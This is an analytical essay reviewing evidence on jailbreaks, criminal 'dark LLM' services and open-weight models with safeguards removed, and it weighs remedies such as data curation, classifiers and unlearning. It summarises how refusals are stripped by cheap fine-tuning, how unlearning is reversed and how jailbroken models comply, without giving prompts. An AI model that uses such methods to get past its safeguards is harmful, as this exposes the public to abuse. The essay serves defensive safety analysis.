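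Finding no universal jailbreak doesn't prove that none exists. On the two weak models, an expert-guided search found roughly ten times as many as a random search, so the result depends heavily on who is searching and for how long. This probably explains part of the difference from the results of the UK AI Security Institute, whose experts spent hours inventing new attacks on earlier systems and always succeeded.

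Safeguards can also get worse from one version to the next. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counts a jailbreak only if at least four of five judges find the reply harmful. A single persuasive message succeeded 3% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.42% against Fable 5, but 7.63% against the later Fable 5.1. Criminal and economic requests, roughly the kind the 2025 preprint covered, were among Fable 5.1's weakest areas. Simple tricks for disguising the text had almost stopped working. Around 50,000 attempts produced 80 harmful replies from Opus 4.8 and 17 from Fable 5.

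Results were worse across a wider range of models. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) extended the poetry work to other literary disguises and tested 31 models. Plainly worded harmful requests succeeded 3.84% of the time, and those in the full benchmark 55.75%. Matteo Prandi, who worked on both studies, said in PC Gamer's *AI is 10 to 20 times more likely to help you build* that models may have been trained on the public test questions. If so, the low 3.84% rate partly reflects familiarity with the test. The team said it had contacted the companies, received no reply, and released its prompts publicly in the hope of getting a response. As with the poems, it is unclear how accurate or usable the models' answers were.

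A low success rate can also mean that a model refuses too much. To account for this, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduces an index that rewards models for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones, including under common jailbreak techniques.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has figures for some of the newest models. In November 2026, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons broke Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards 5.7% of the time and GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4%. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 69% for Gemini 4 Neon and 25% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Real attempts are not independent, and a company that monitors for misuse may close the account long before the twentieth attempt.

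## How serious is the threat from dark LLMs, and would the proposed remedies work?

Fire and colleagues did not test WormGPT, FraudGPT or any similar product, so their warning about models with no safeguards must rest on other evidence. Criminals lie about what they sell, and investigators who tried such products often got much less than advertised.

### What the criminal products can do

WormGPT appeared in July 2023. According to Unit 42, the research group at security company Palo Alto Networks, its creator reportedly built it on GPT-J, a free model with six billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and claimed to have trained it further on malware code and phishing templates. Researchers who tried it found that it wrote fluent, persuasive scam emails. The creator closed it that summer, blaming bad publicity. Others took over the name, but the original had been gone for nearly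 two years when Fire and colleagues used it as an example.

FraudGPT may be a worse example. Its seller advertised about two dozen features, including undetectable malware and a checker for stolen credit cards. Cisco Talos negotiated for access and received a username and password that did not work. The seller then asked for cryptocurrency to pay for a "crack" of FraudGPT's login page. Talos concluded that there was no working product, and other buyers confirmed that the seller had cheated them too.

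Later services do at least respond to prompts. In 2025 Unit 42 tested WormGPT 4, which reuses the old name, and KawaiiGPT, which often took less than five minutes to set up. In August 2026 the security company Sophos found another service, Luciferus, on a hacking forum, as Markovic (2026) reports in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*.

| Product | What the seller advertises | What investigators got |
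|---|---|---|
| FraudGPT | Malware, phishing pages, checks on stolen cards | Nothing, because the login never worked |
| WormGPT 4 | An AI "without boundaries" for $50 a month | A script that locks PDF files for ransom, and a ransom note |
| KawaiiGPT | A custom-built model, free of charge | A bank phishing email, a ransom note, and simple scripts for spreading through a network and stealing email |
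| Luciferus | A proprietary model with 120 billion parameters, for $22 to $75 a month | Code for a simple remote-access trojan, which Sophos did not run |

These services will answer requests that a mainstream chatbot should refuse, but it is less clear how much the answers help a criminal. Unit 42 calls the ransomware script functional but KawaiiGPT's scripts rudimentary. It concludes that attackers are actively using such models, but describes no attack that it traced to one. Its evidence of use is a Telegram channel for WormGPT 4 with 571 subscribers and a statement by KawaiiGPT's maker that the tool had just over 500 registered users. Some of these subscribers and users are probably researchers and reporters. Talos, Unit 42 and Sophos all belong to companies that sell security products, which gives them a reason to make the threat sound frightening, although Talos also found that one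 product didn't exist.

### Do criminals still prefer ordinary chatbots?

Talos thinks many criminals abuse legitimate models instead. Running a good model without safeguards on one's own machine takes a lot of computing power, and the market in criminal models is full of fraud. The size of the jailbreaking scene fits this view. Fire and colleagues report that one Reddit forum on jailbreaking ChatGPT had about 141,000 members, nearly 250 times as many as WormGPT 4's channel, though most of them are surely not criminals.

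Newer evidence weakens both of Talos's reasons. WormGPT 4 and Luciferus are online services, so customers need no special hardware, and both produced output when researchers tried them. Sophos calls Luciferus a more stable option than a jailbreak, which stops working once the chatbot's maker patches it. That stability would appeal to a criminal who needs the same tool every day. But neither Unit 42 nor Sophos measured how many criminals had switched, so Talos may still be right about what most of them do.

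Sophos also doubts that Luciferus has its own model. It suspects, with low confidence, that the service runs on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, and thinks that many similar services are open models with extra training or instructions. Building a model from scratch takes money and expertise that few criminals have. If Sophos is right, the danger from dark LLMs depends less on the criminals' skill than on how good the best open-weight models are and how easily someone can remove their safeguards.

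### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off because every request passed through servers it controlled. But an open-weight model is a set of files, and anyone who has downloaded them can run the model without the developer seeing the questions or being able to change the answers. The developer can publish a safer version, but a criminal has no reason to install it. Fire and colleagues are right that no company, update or regulation can erase a model saved on a private computer.

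Removing the refusals is also cheap. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

The paper probably goes too far in warning that powerful models may soon be available to "anyone with a laptop or even a mobile phone". GPT-J would fit on a good laptop, but Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Even at half a byte per parameter, it would take up about 1.4 terabytes, dozens of times the memory of an ordinary laptop. Most criminals would have to rent servers to run it, or pay someone else who had. A cloud company that checked how its servers were being used might then notice what they were doing.

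### What open models could do by late 2026

In July 2026 the strongest open models still seemed well behind the top US models at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart jointly tested the open model Kimi K3 and published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

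Two months later Anthropic published a more worrying comparison, which Vonk summarises. GLM-5.3 turned known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for public release about five months earlier, succeeded in 56. On a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.3's predecessor did so in none. One researcher left GLM-5.3 working on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. It found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

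This means that an ability one company had restricted was available for download within half a year. It doesn't mean that open models had caught up with the best closed ones, since Anthropic competes with Z.ai and Mythos Preview was no longer Anthropic's newest model. The paper's warning about irreversible release looks much stronger on this evidence than on that of FraudGPT.

Open models also tend to have weaker safeguards. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst in a comparison of how models behave as autonomous agents.

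In July 2026, the security company Mindgard jailbroke two of Moonshot's models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, and got instructions for making biological weapons, as Wolman (2026) reports in *פרצת אבטחה מסוכנת* ("Dangerous security breach") on the Israeli news site ynet. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, the Lancaster researcher who had commented on the 2025 preprint, told the BBC that the jailbroken model would take on any task and even recommend further malicious acts. Fire's team had described almost the same behaviour more than a year earlier.

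Mindgard says it told Moonshot about its findings on 27 July. Moonshot began an internal investigation and did not dispute the findings, but criticised Mindgard for publishing them. Mindgard kept the main details of its method secret, and it is unclear whether the instructions would have worked. Moonshot can fix its own apps, but not the copies of its open models that other people already have.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

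Fire and colleagues propose five remedies: cleaner training data, filters, machine unlearning, continuous red teaming, and public awareness with restricted access. Once someone has a model's weights, a technical remedy helps only if the developer built it into the model before release and it is hard to undo.

Curation has the best chance of meeting that test. A developer screens documents before training and removes those on topics such as nerve agents, so the model never learns from them. Someone who later strips out the model's refusals can then get little information on those topics from it.

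For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models substantially resisted attempts to teach them the subject through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, so a model that can search the web might recover some of what the developer removed.

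Moonshot tried curating the training data of a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before releasing the model's weights. According to Maier, the company found that the model was getting better at hacking as a by-product of further training. It traced this to security material in the general data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and reward. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. Moonshot then gave the model recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, along with the source code and a short hint, and allowed it three attempts at a working attack.

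Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the released version solved 81% of these tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version that kept the security material and 33.3% for the older Kimi K3. Removing this material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

Hacking is a hard case for curation because repairing flaws and exploiting them take much the same skill, as in the Fable dispute. Recipes for particular weapons are probably easier to separate from useful knowledge. Moonshot also started curating late. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so it presumably kept whatever security knowledge was already in K3. The result is therefore weak evidence against filtering training data from the start, which is what the *Deep Ignorance*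 team did.

Other developers can also undo the benefit. In Moonshot's own test, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, so a criminal who finds K3.1 Pro too limited can download V4.1-Flash instead.

In Ben-Gurion University's statement, Rokach said that models can "connect the dots", which also counts against the team's own remedy. A developer can delete a document that explains how to make a poison, but a capable model might work out the same steps from ordinary chemistry, and deleting all of that would make the model useless to chemists. Curation may therefore protect less as models get better at reasoning. *Deep Ignorance* can't show how much less, because its models were small.

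### Do jailbreaks come from the training data?

Cleaner training data would limit what a jailbreak can extract. It probably wouldn't make refusals reliable, though Fire and colleagues' explanation of jailbreaks implies that it would.

In the jailbreak-tax experiments, existing attacks got models to answer ordinary mathematics problems that Nikolić's team had trained them to refuse. Some of these problems were harmless grade-school arithmetic, so the weakness seems to lie in the refusal training rather than in harmful training data. A defender of the paper could reply that the models had also been trained on a lot of harmful text, which might have weakened their refusals more generally. Comparing models trained on more and less harmful text would test that reply, provided both had been trained to refuse the same harmless questions.

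Tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro support the same conclusion. The model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but a jailbreak raised that to as much as 99.4% (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*). Although Moonshot had cut security material from the later training, the model's refusals of hacking requests still failed.

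### Filters around the model

The paper calls input and output filters "LLM firewalls" and recommends them as a standard part of any deployment. Its examples are IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's Llama Guard.

Anthropic's version, Constitutional Classifiers, starts from a written list of what the model may and may not discuss. Anthropic uses a language model to generate many examples of each and trains the filters on them. For example, Claude will answer questions about mustard but not about mustard gas, according to *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks* in Communications of the ACM.

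*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that the filters cut the success rate of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running costs rose by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a cheaper design that screens every exchange with a light check and passes only suspicious ones to a more thorough check. That system refused 0.05% of real traffic and gave strong protection during more than 1,700 hours of red teaming. Mrinank Sharma, who led the original work, has said that no security system is perfect and that the aim is to make a jailbreak take enough effort to deter most people.

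For a company's own chatbot, this is probably the most useful of the five remedies. It requires no change to the main model, and the company can retrain the filter when someone reports a new trick. But Anthropic aims these filters mainly at weapons of mass destruction, and much of what Fire's team asked about was ordinary crime. Broader filters would have to screen many more innocent questions about drugs, money and computer security.

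Filters offer almost no protection against a dark LLM. A developer can publish a filter such as Llama Guard alongside Llama, but the person running the model decides whether to turn it on.

### Making a model forget

Machine unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model after training. A typical method trains the model a little more so that it does badly on text about a chosen subject, such as virology for weapons, but as well as before on everything else. This takes far less computation than training a new model on cleaner data.

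Unfortunately, the knowledge often comes back. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that they could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of further training. The *Deep Ignorance* models resisted thousands of steps. The two studies used different models and attacks, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large. Unlearning seems mostly to suppress knowledge that is still in the weights, whereas a filtered model has to learn it for the first time.

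Fire and colleagues hope that unlearning, "if perfected", could remove dangerous abilities from models that developers have already released. It could do this for models on a company's servers, but the idea that it could also fix downloaded models contradicts the paper's own section on irreversibility. The developer can't reach a downloaded copy, and a criminal won't voluntarily run an unlearning program on it.

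### Red teaming, public awareness and access

Red teaming finds weaknesses but doesn't repair them. Fire and colleagues want developers to keep permanent red teams, publish the results and pay bounties to outsiders who find flaws. The developer of a hosted model can soon use a successful attack to train a new filter. For open-weight models, red teaming is useful mainly before release. The attack on K3.1 Pro became public on 9 November 2026, five days after Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. Disclosing the attack can help Moonshot with its next model and warn businesses that use this one, but Moonshot can't repair the copies that people have already downloaded.

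A developer that red-teams a model early can withhold the weights or remove more material before releasing them. The red-teaming should include retraining the model to remove its refusals, since a criminal with the weights can do the same.

The last remedy is the vaguest. Fire and colleagues want governments, educators and civil society to treat unaligned models as a security risk comparable to unlicensed weapons, and to restrict casual access, especially for minors. But unlike a gun, a model is a file that anyone can copy for almost nothing. Talos points out that people can get uncensored models through ordinary, legal software for running AI at home, and some security professionals use such models in their work.

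Restrictions could still matter for casual users. KawaiiGPT was available on GitHub, a mainstream site for sharing code, and WormGPT 4 was advertised on Telegram. GitHub can remove a page and Telegram can close a channel, which would stop some teenagers and delay some criminals. Neither step would affect anyone who already had a copy. The paper gives no evidence on how well such measures work.

Publicity led WormGPT's creator to shut down the original, but it also made the name famous enough for other sellers to copy.
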